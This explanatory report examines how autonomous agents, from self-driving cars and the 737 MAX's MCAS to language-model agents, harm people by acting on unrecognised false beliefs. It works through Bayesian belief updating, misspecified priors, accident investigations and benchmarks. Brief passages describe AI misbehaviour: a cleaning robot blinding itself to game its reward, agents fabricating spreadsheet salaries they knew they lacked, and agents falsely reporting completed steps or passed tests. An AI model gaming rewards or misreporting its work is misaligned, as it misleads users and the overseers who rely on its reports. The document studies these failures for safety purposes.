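# Agents with unrecognised false beliefs about their environment, and the harm that follows

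## What does it mean for an agent to hold a false belief without knowing it?

An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a driverless car or a large language model that works through a command line or an email account. Its environment is everything outside it that it can observe or affect. The agent forms beliefs about its environment from its observations, which are incomplete and sometimes wrong, and from what it already knew or assumed. A belief here is something the agent treats as true, or as true with some probability, when it chooses an action. A false belief is unrecognised if the agent acts on it and nothing in the agent flags it as doubtful. An agent with such a belief can hurt someone even if its goal is harmless and it plans competently.

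Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* ("doxastic" means relating to belief), gives a toy example. A self-driving car called ego is meant to turn across the lane of an oncoming car, but avoiding a collision takes priority. The road is a row of tiles. Ego starts on the first, the junction is at the second, and the oncoming car starts on the fourth. A fast car covers two tiles in its first move and one in each later move, so it has already left the junction when ego turns into it. A slow car covers one tile per move and reaches the junction at the same time as ego. So, counterintuitively, ego should turn if the oncoming car is fast and drive straight on if it is slow.

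Ego cannot measure speed, so it judges speed by colour. It correctly takes red cars to be fast and blue cars to be slow, but its sensor swaps the two colours at a distance of two tiles or more. When a slow blue car approaches from that distance, ego sees a red car, concludes that it is fast, and plans a turn that would be correct if the car were fast.

In Rakow's first version, the sensor starts working as the cars draw closer, and ego drops the plan in time. In a later version the swap is permanent, and an ego that acts on its beliefs would turn into the slow car's path. A designer who knew of the fault could still write a rule that produces the right moves. But Rakow points out that the rule would make no sense from ego's perspective, because ego would turn when it expected a crash and drive on when it expected none.

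### How an agent forms a belief

The state is the full condition of the environment so far as it matters to the task: here, where both cars are and whether the other one is fast. The observation is what reaches the agent, a perceived colour. The prior is the set of probabilities or assumptions that the agent brings to the situation before it observes anything there. Where observations do not fix the state, the environment is partially observable, and the standard mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process. An agent in such a process that has belief b, takes action a and then receives observation o should move to a new belief b′ by this rule:

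b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The term b(s) is the probability the agent gave to state s before it acted. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into the new state s′. Multiplying the two and summing over every possible old state s gives the probability of s′ after the action but before the agent observes the result. O(o | s′, a) is the probability of seeing o if the new state is s′, so multiplying by it gives more weight to the states that make this observation more likely. The sign ∝ ("proportional to") means that the agent then rescales the results to add up to one.

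Rakow's model has no probabilities, but they are easy to add. Suppose ego starts at even odds between fast and slow and assumes that its sensor gets the colour right 95 times in 100. A car does not change type as it moves, so the forecast stays at even odds. Ego then sees red, which gives 0.95 × 0.5 for fast and 0.05 × 0.5 for slow. After rescaling, ego is 95 per cent sure that the car is fast. Ego's arithmetic is correct, but if the sensor in fact gets the colour *wrong* 95 times in 100 at that distance, the right answer is 5 per cent.

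Error can come from the observation o, such as a misread colour, a stale log file or a forged message, or from the assumptions the agent uses to interpret it, namely T, O and the starting b. A bad reading does limited damage to an agent whose O allows for bad readings; ego goes wrong because its sensor is misleading but reliable according to its O. An agent with a wrong T is surprised by the results of its own actions, as when a car brakes on ice but its model uses the stopping distance for dry tarmac. The starting b matters most when it gives a state zero probability. If T also offers no way into that state from any other, the rule multiplies by zero at every step and no observation can bring the state back. A model is misspecified if its set of possible worlds leaves out the actual one, and Rakow's framework explicitly allows for systems that do not believe the truth is possible.

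Engineers put some of these assumptions in by hand. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) calls them "hard beliefs", and its examples include a speed limit of 50 km/h in settled areas and the rule that a driver who promises to give way will do so. It prefers the word "belief" even here because the system has no access to the ground truth and can only *treat* a statement as knowledge. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (Patrício and Jamshidnejad, 2022) uses an everyday example to separate such standing assumptions from passing beliefs. Someone believes that a friend who left an hour ago to fetch medicine is now in the city centre. That belief will change within minutes, while the knowledge of where the drugstore is hardly ever changes. If the drugstore has moved, every guess about the friend will be based on the wrong location.

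### What sets it apart from other failures

Acknowledged uncertainty is the condition most similar to an unrecognised false belief. An autonomous car may have no information about whether the road ahead is slippery, but as Rakow notes, it has to keep driving because it cannot and should not stop on the spot. It can consider several possible road conditions and slow down to suit the worst of them. An agent with an unrecognised false belief treats the question as settled, so it has no reason to slow down or seek more information.

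A speaker lies only if they assert something they don't believe. Smolin and Wilder (2026) write in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that deception requires *knowingly* misleading someone. Suppose a coding agent tells its user that all the tests passed when some had failed. If the agent had read the failure report, it lied. If it had opened last week's report by mistake and seen only passes, it told the user what it believed, but the user is just as misinformed.

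Lack of skill is also different from false belief. A driver who judges the oncoming car correctly, decides to go straight on and clips the kerb has true beliefs and a sound goal, but steers badly.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest contrast between false beliefs and harmful goals, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for an office free of messes, it might switch off its own vision so that it finds none. Better information would not help, because the objective is wrong. A robot that has never encountered a pet, by contrast, may have a good objective and still try to wash the office dog with soap. The paper classes such failures separately, as cases where the designer specified the right objective and the system would have behaved correctly if its beliefs had been perfect. This suggests a rough test,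 which is whether the agent would still take the harmful action if its belief were corrected. If ego were told that the car is slow, for example, it would drive straight on.

These failures can look identical from outside. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a software agent can make the same poor move because it has a wrong picture of the state, has a bad preference or fails to use available information, and that each problem needs a different repair. For example, a better sensor would not help a robot that blinds itself.

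### What "belief" can mean for a language model

The word "belief" is fairly easy to apply to ego, because Rakow's model represents ego's beliefs as a separate object. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next. It has no such object, so an observer who wants to know what it believes has to decide where to look.

An agent's beliefs can be inferred from its statements, its activations and its actions. Its statements include its answers to questions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts. Its activations are the numbers that pass through the network's layers as it works, and researchers train a small separate model, called a probe, to extract the facts they encode. Its actions also presuppose beliefs. An agent that deletes a database without first making a backup acts as though the database were disposable,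 whatever it has stated about it.

Many philosophers and computer scientists doubt that the word "belief" applies to language models. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) contrasts a language model with a woman asked for directions to a university. She pictures the possible routes, forms a belief about which will work, wants to answer sincerely, and so names a train and a stop. The paper argues that a language model draws on stored information about sequences of encoded text, and that neither its training nor its processing gives reason to credit it with beliefs about what the words mean. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has similarly argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, since all it fundamentally does is predict sequences.

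Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A text predictor might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict. The reply is good, but it shows only that such tracking is possible, and Herrmann and Levinstein set aside the questions about meaning and communicative intent. They also accept that models may turn out to have nothing belief-like inside. They propose four standards for judging whether an internal representation is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, which means that the model draws on the representation in producing its output. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

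The accuracy standard is a problem for studying false beliefs. Researchers test a probe on cases where the truth is known and the model should have it right. When the probe then gives a reading that doesn't match the truth, either the model has a false belief or the probe has misread it, and researchers can't tell which from the reading alone.

The best evidence for using the word "belief" is behavioural. Smolin and Wilder asked each of several models 16 differently framed questions about 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared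 with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often acted only at higher confidence when the same choice was framed as a bet. The study covered only one-off decisions about a yes-or-no unknown, which are very different from an agent's work over several hours. Smolin and Wilder also concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the number is a belief.

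*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) separates an epistemic view of belief, as holding a proposition true, from a functionalist one, on which beliefs are internal maps that guide behaviour. Whether an agent has beliefs in the epistemic sense matters little for questions about harm, because an agent that acts on a wrong map can delete someone's database whether or not it holds any proposition true.

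The distinction between the three senses matters because an agent can believe something in one sense but not in another. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its activations well before a monitor could tell it from the chain of thought, especially on easy recall questions. Meanwhile, the model kept writing as if undecided. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions in simplified medical diagnosis. The decisions carried information about the patient's true condition that the stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small in the strongest models.

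Okcu and colleagues had a fairly small open model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a grid of walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases they highlight, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it. On positions withheld from the probe's training, their probe identified the model's exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 13.1 per cent afterwards, although the model's moves fit the decoded beliefs better after reasoning. A probe shows what an observer can decode, which need not be what the model believes or uses, so Okcu and colleagues do not conclude that the model loses track of where it is as it reasons.

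The claim that a model "believed" something false is incomplete until it specifies whether the model stated the belief, encoded it or acted on it. Harm comes from the false beliefs a model acts on. Such a belief is *unrecognised* only if nothing the model states or encodes contradicts it. For example, a model that reports a wall and then walks into it does not have an unrecognised false belief about the wall. Methods exist for comparing these three senses of belief, though none gives direct access to a belief.

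A false belief can belong to one session of a model and be absent from the next, even though both run on the same network and start from the same evidence. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and give a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with the particular reasoning that came before them.

### The 2016 statement of the problem

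Amodei and colleagues described this safety concern in 2016, with mostly classifiers and game-playing agents in mind. A machine-learning system in conditions unlike its training may perform badly and also wrongly assume that it is performing well. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones, often while remaining highly confident. A classifier that makes this mistake produces a wrong label that no one checks, but an agent can do more harm because it acts on its mistake. In their example, an agent controlling a power grid wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage in some region, concludes that more power is urgently needed, and overloads the grid. They wrote that any agent whose perception or reasoning was trained on the wrong distribution may "badly misunderstand its situation" and take harmful actions without realising that they are harmful.

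"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that a system in unfamiliar conditions should often perform well and should know when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a human. The paper also notes that a safety check can share the fault it is meant to catch. For example, a check that relies on the vision system to tell whether a route is clear will fail silently if that system is wrong.

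The statement traces the misunderstanding to training, but false beliefs can have other causes. Ego's comes from a faulty sensor, and an agent with excellent training can still act on an out-of-date file.

Later safety work has tended to put such failures in their own category without analysing them further. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates mistakes, where a system causes harm without realising it, from misuse and misalignment. It judges mistakes much less likely to cause severe harm and puts them out of scope. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a company it calls RobotCorp. The case allows a 1 in 20,000 probability of harm without human malice, split equally between mistakes and scheming by the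 AI. It then analyses scheming and leaves mistakes to a separate safety case.

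## How does limited perception give an agent false beliefs?

An agent can form a false belief from its observations in four ways. A relevant fact may be hidden, two different states may look the same, a sensor may give a false reading, or the agent may misinterpret a correct one. Accidents often involve several of these, and poor design or management usually helps turn the false belief into harm.

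### Four ways that perception fails

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car drove past a queue of five cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, a student got out of the last car in the queue and quickly crossed the road through the gap in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but still hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board described her injuries as minor.

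A queue of cars can hide a child from every camera on a vehicle, even if all the cameras work. The vehicle forms a false belief only if it treats the space it cannot see as empty.

Two states can also produce the same observation when nothing blocks the view. Robotics researchers call this perceptual aliasing. Suppose a software agent searches a shared drive for a contract and gets no results. Either the contract does not exist or the agent's account lacks permission to see it, and the screen looks the same in both cases. In the belief update rule, O(o | s′, a) has the same value for both states, so the observation leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the agent thought before searching that the contract was nine times as likely to be non-existent as restricted, it should still think so after a hundred searches. To find out which is true, it has to do something else, such as check its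 permissions.

A sensor can also give a false reading, as a thermometer does in direct sunlight. Errors can also arise in an encoder, the component that turns a raw signal such as an image into the numbers the rest of the agent works with. An encoder that shrinks a scanned invoice may lose the decimal point. The agent then reasons about an invoice for a hundred times the real amount, and it cannot tell from the numbers it receives that a point is missing.

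Finally, the agent can receive a correct report and draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a backup program prints "0 files copied", and an agent takes the zero to mean there were no errors. A better sensor would not prevent this mistake.

### How repeated readings create false confidence

A second look can make a false belief stronger. Suppose a driverless car approaches a crossing that is occupied 2 per cent of the time. Its detector is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not anyone is there, and it reads "clear".

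The detector could give that reading because someone is there and it missed them, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Or the crossing could be empty and the detector right, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. The chance that the crossing is occupied is therefore:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.931) = 0.107 per cent

The car then takes a second reading, which is also clear. If errors in the two readings are independent, the probabilities become 0.02 × 0.05² = 0.00005 and 0.98 × 0.95² = 0.88445, and the chance that someone is there falls to 0.0057 per cent.

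But if the cause of the detector's error, such as a van parked in front of the crossing, lasts through both readings, the second will match the first whether the first was right or wrong. The second reading therefore adds no information, and the correct figure is still 0.107 per cent.

This small difference is enough to change the car's decision. If a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and a stop carries a penalty of 1, driving on has an expected penalty of 10.7 at the correct probability, so the car should stop. A car that treats the readings as independent calculates an expected penalty of 0.57 and drives on.

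Even partial dependence between the readings can reverse the decision. The car should stop whenever the chance of a person is above 1 in 10,000. If the second reading repeats the first 5 per cent of the time and is independent otherwise, driving has an expected loss of about 1.1. The car is wrong about its own detector, and more readings of the same kind make the error worse. After ten readings that all repeated the first, the car would be almost certain that the crossing was empty, though it would know no more than it did after one.

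### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car's radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system recorded no sensor failures. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software interpreted what it detected:

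| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
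| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and from a "goal" typical of its class. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was generally to travel along it. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions. A woman was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object with no history of crossing.

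The software never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it could have predicted that she would cross. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. This mistaken prior assumption made the misclassification much harder to correct.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, but other design choices then limited the car's braking. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to suppress emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when this delay began. When the delay ended, the software calculated that the braking its design allowed could not prevent a collision. In that situation, it was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, and not to use maximum braking just to soften the impact.

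Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision-warning and emergency-braking systems to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

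The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's light supervision of testing. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of what they were doing.

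Uber knew that its software was unfinished and relied mainly on one operator to protect against the software's mistakes. Blaming her first is reasonable given her job, but the software's false belief was foreseeable, and a company that expects such errors also has to plan for the operator getting bored.

### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then moved off again towards the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet.

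Cruise explained the decision in a recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The car's collision-detection software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Cruise had designed the car to pull out of traffic after such a collision to avoid creating another hazard. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the woman's lower legs stayed visible to one of the side cameras, but the software did not classify or track her.

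This is mostly a case of misreading, although most of the woman's body was also hidden. Pulling over is a sensible goal, and the car would presumably have stayed still if it had recognised that someone was underneath. But the design was also at fault, because the rule let the car move off just after hitting something in front of it, without first establishing where that thing had gone. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still in a similar case.

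Cruise's managers made it harder for regulators to learn about the dragging, though they did not cause it. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In a 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the false belief came from a bad sensor reading. A flight-control program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing can stall and lose lift, so MCAS responded to a high reading by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

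On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off, while the right one showed about 15. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault, but the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. On both flights, MCAS acted as though the nose was dangerously high and pushed it down. When the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could start again five seconds later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

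Each aircraft had a second, working sensor on the other side of the nose, but MCAS used only one sensor per flight. Comparing their readings would have exposed the fault, because a calibration error in one sensor doesn't affect the other, though it couldn't have shown which sensor was right.

Indonesia's accident investigators found many other faults in the Lion Air case. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS command. It had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and a warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on that aircraft. A US congressional inquiry in 2020 also blamed Boeing's management and the aviation regulator's weak oversight. MCAS had a false belief only in a very weak sense, since it was a simple program that could not represent doubt about its input, although the engineers who connected it to one sensor could have given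 it that ability.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the children are safe. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo after a media report that one of its cars had failed to stay stopped for a bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December.

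According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had seen the school buses and had stopped or begun to stop. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 it released an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

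The cars perceived the bus well enough but had a false belief about what its driver was trying to do. Waymo mainly changed the decision rule, so the updated software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This fix is sound because even a car that really is blocking a school bus should not drive past while children are boarding. The car can still misjudge the driver's intentions, but it can now do so without breaking the law.

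Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent one of Waymo's remote workers, in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus.

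Unlike the cars in the recall, this one was uncertain and asked for help. The worker's answer then gave it a false belief, much as a faulty sensor would have. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it is unclear whether the car gave any weight to its own images of the lights once it had the answer. Human drivers did no better here, since they drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

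Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB is also investigating an incident in Austin on 25 March 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

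The recall report's explanation is probably incomplete. In the January incident, for example, the same illegal manoeuvre had a different cause. Correcting one false belief does little to correct others that lead to the same action.

### Perception in language-model agents

A language-model agent perceives its environment through observations such as web pages, screenshots, messages and the output of its tools. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) models such an agent's work as a partially observable Markov decision process. The survey uses "hallucination" for fictitious or mistaken operations that come from overconfidence, which is close to acting on an unrecognised false belief. It groups hallucinations by the stage where they occur: reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication with other agents.

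They define a perception hallucination as a significant deviation of the agent's internal observation from the actual environment. They give two causes. One is a sensor malfunction, such as lens distortion in a camera or drift in a motion sensor. The other is limited encoding, which can affect a single kind of input or the combination of several. A model may overlook small details in an image, partly because of its architecture and partly because of poor training data. It may also fail to match an image with its accompanying text. As it generates its answer, its expectations about language can override what the image shows. Such an agent might report a missing "Submit" button as present at the bottom of a form because forms usually have one.

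In Lin and colleagues' formula for an agent's perception, each new observation depends on the agent's current belief as well as on the environment and the last action. The standard model leaves out the belief. If their formula is right, a false belief can distort the evidence that should correct it. But their survey classifies causes without measuring how often each one occurs. Its perception category also leaves out some misreadings. For example, the execution category would cover an agent that wrongly claims to have completed a step.

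*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures failures and distinguishes actions that are unfaithful to the task instructions, the session history, or what the agent can currently observe. In one case of the last kind, an agent has to tell two colleagues, Mike and Mark, that their passwords are invalid. It writes to Mike and then clicks to open its chat with Mark. The click fails, and the page still shows the chat with Mike. The agent carries on as though the click had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike.

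Failures like this are hard to reproduce because an agent may take a different route each time it attempts a task. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran agents in six simulated environments, including a software company and an online shop, and looked for the points where the agents tended to go wrong. They froze each session just before the decision and saved all the information the agent had, so that they could give the same snapshot to any model and ask for the next action. To test failed clicks, for example, they replaced the page that should have appeared with the page from the step before. They also used the model o4-mini to write more variations.

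They kept only snapshots that contained enough evidence for the right decision. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents misread good evidence, and it has little to say about hidden facts or broken sensors. The same o4-mini model then judged each agent's written reasoning and action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. Zhang and colleagues report the share of hallucinated actions by situation, and not for the three categories. For the eleven models that completed the whole test, the rates were:

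| Situation | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague asks something the agent cannot know | 32.3% | 49.6% |
| An action has no effect | 20.5% | 56.4% |
| The goal is impossible | 41.2% | 65.0% |
| The instructions are unclear or misleading | 20.3% | 49.3% |
| The history contains repeated actions | 22.7% | 59.1% |
| The history contains actions that failed | 18.5% | 40.4% |
| A pop-up appears | 0% | 15.0% |
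| Overall | 29.0% | 44.2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate and Llama 3.1 70B the highest. Impossible goals caused the most trouble. In one such task, a GPT-4o agent had to sort a list by a column called "Company eye", which did not exist. It selected the "Company" column instead, although it could have reported that the task was impossible.

These rates don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose moments at which failure was likely. The judge agreed with human annotators on only about 76 per cent of a sample of 160 cases, so small differences between models mean little. Some hallucinated actions also don't involve a false belief about the environment. For example, Zhang and colleagues include agents that noticed a failed action and then filled a spreadsheet with made-up salaries, even though they knew they lacked the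 information.

The failed clicks are the best evidence of false beliefs, because many agents wrote that they were now in the new chat while the page showed the old one. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training on open-ended conversation causes these beliefs, since it rewards a model for filling gaps with something plausible. The models they used date from 2024 and early 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so the rates are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The format of the observations may also matter, since the pop-ups caused few errors when agents received them as text, but earlier studies that used screenshots found agents easy to distract.

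## How does prior knowledge give an agent false beliefs?

An agent can observe its environment accurately and still reach a false belief, because it interprets what it sees using assumptions it already holds. Those assumptions may be wrong because its training left something out, the world has changed since, or someone told it something untrue. Whether observation can then correct the agent depends largely on whether its prior gives the truth any probability.

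### Small probabilities and zero probabilities

Suppose an operator tells a software agent that it is offline and working with a simulated copy of the internet, when it is actually connected to the real one. The agent trusts its instructions but allows for a mistake, so it gives "connected" a probability of 0.1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 999. It then finds independent clues, such as a news page dated that morning. If each clue is three times as likely when the agent is connected as when it is offline, each one multiplies the odds on "connected" by three. After six clues the odds are 729 to 999, so the agent still thinks it is more likely to be offline. After the seventh they are 2,187 to 999, and it thinks it is more likely to be connected.

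Another agent might learn much less from the same clues. If it thinks simulation builders copy real websites in great detail, it will expect to see fresh news pages offline too. Suppose it reads each clue as favouring "connected" by only 1.1 to 1. It then needs 73 clues, because 1.1⁷² is about 956 and 1.1⁷³ is about 1,051, and if its prior were zero, no number of clues would be enough.

| Clues seen | "Connected", if each clue counts 3 to 1 | "Connected", if each clue counts 1.1 to 1 | "Connected", from a prior of zero |
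|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.13% | 0% |
| 6 | 42% | 0.18% | 0% |
| 7 | 69% | 0.19% | 0% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.26% | 0% |
| 73 | Over 99.9% | 51% | 0% |

An agent that treats each clue as weak evidence updates its belief in the right direction each time, but so slowly that in a short session it would look much like an agent with a prior of zero. The two can still act differently when they weigh up the consequences of an action. If an agent sees a 0.1 per cent chance that it is connected, it should refuse any action whose harm, if it is connected, would be more than about a thousand times the benefit if it is offline, but an agent that sees no chance would not refuse however large the harm.

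### What an agent learns when it has ruled out the truth

An agent that has ruled out the truth doesn't stop learning. It moves towards whichever of its remaining hypotheses best predicts what it sees. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the probabilities of such a learner end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for a much broader class of models: the learner's probability gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For a true distribution p and a hypothesis q, this divergence is:

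D(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the true probability of observation x, and q(x) is the probability the hypothesis assigns to it. The logarithm measures how much more likely x is under the truth than under the hypothesis, and the sum averages this over all observations, weighted by their true probabilities. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis assigns every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise.

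Suppose an agent uses an online service that fails 30 per cent of the time. The agent considers only two possibilities: the service is healthy and fails 10 per cent of the time, or it is breaking down and fails 50 per cent of the time. Both rates are wrong by 20 percentage points, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real rate, using natural logarithms, is 0.154 for "healthy" and 0.082 for "breaking down". The agent will settle on "breaking down" because its divergence is smaller. If the agent starts at even odds and sees 30 failures in 100 calls, which matches the real rate, it becomes 99.9 per cent sure that the service fails half the time.

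The agent becomes so confident because the update rule only compares its hypotheses with each other. A rate of 50 per cent makes 30 failures in 100 very unlikely, but a rate of 10 per cent makes them even less likely. An agent that also checked whether either hypothesis fitted the data would have good reason to doubt both.

Berk also found that the final set can contain more than one hypothesis, and that the learner's probabilities may never settle. In the example, the two hypotheses are equally close to the truth if the real failure rate is about 26.8 per cent. The agent will then keep switching between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

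The nearest hypothesis is the one that best predicts the agent's observations, which may not be the one that leads to the least harm. If an agent has ruled out being connected to the internet, the nearest hypothesis left may be that it is offline in an excellent simulation. That hypothesis predicts almost every web page correctly, but it is wrong about whether real people own the accounts the agent is about to delete.

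### Training that leaves things out

Developers often train agents in simulators because mistakes there do little harm. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. An agent trained in it has no feature for telling an ambulance from other traffic, so on a real road it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. This resembles perceptual aliasing, except that a camera may show the ambulance clearly and the agent still has no way to represent how it differs from other traffic.

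In their definition, a simulator state s_sim is a blind spot if:

∃ s_real such that A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1

Here s_real is a real state that the agent cannot tell apart from s_sim, π_sim(s_sim) is the action it learned to take in s_sim, and A equals 1 if that action is unacceptable. One bad case is enough to make the state a blind spot, so a hundred safe drives through the same apparent state don't show that it is safe. There may have been no ambulance on any of them. More practice in the simulator doesn't help either, because the simulator has no ambulances.

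Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in two simple games. In one, based on *Flappy Bird*, an agent learned to steer a bird between pipes and to fly high. The researchers then made some of the pipes copper, a difference the agent could not see, and deducted 100 points for flying high near one. The agent averaged about −316 points, compared with +13 when a simulated expert chose every move.

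They also trained a separate model to predict the agent's blind spots, so the agent could ask the expert for help there. When this model learned from the expert's corrections of the agent's play, the agent asked for help 14 per cent of the time and scored −125. When it learned from watching the expert play and then from the expert's judgements of the moves on which the agent would have differed, the agent asked only 5 per cent of the time and scored −373, worse than with no help. The expert had flown low from the start, so the model learned little about the dangerous places where the agent would end up. The method also depends on blind spots correlating with something the agent can perceive, as ambulances might with a vehicle's size or colour.

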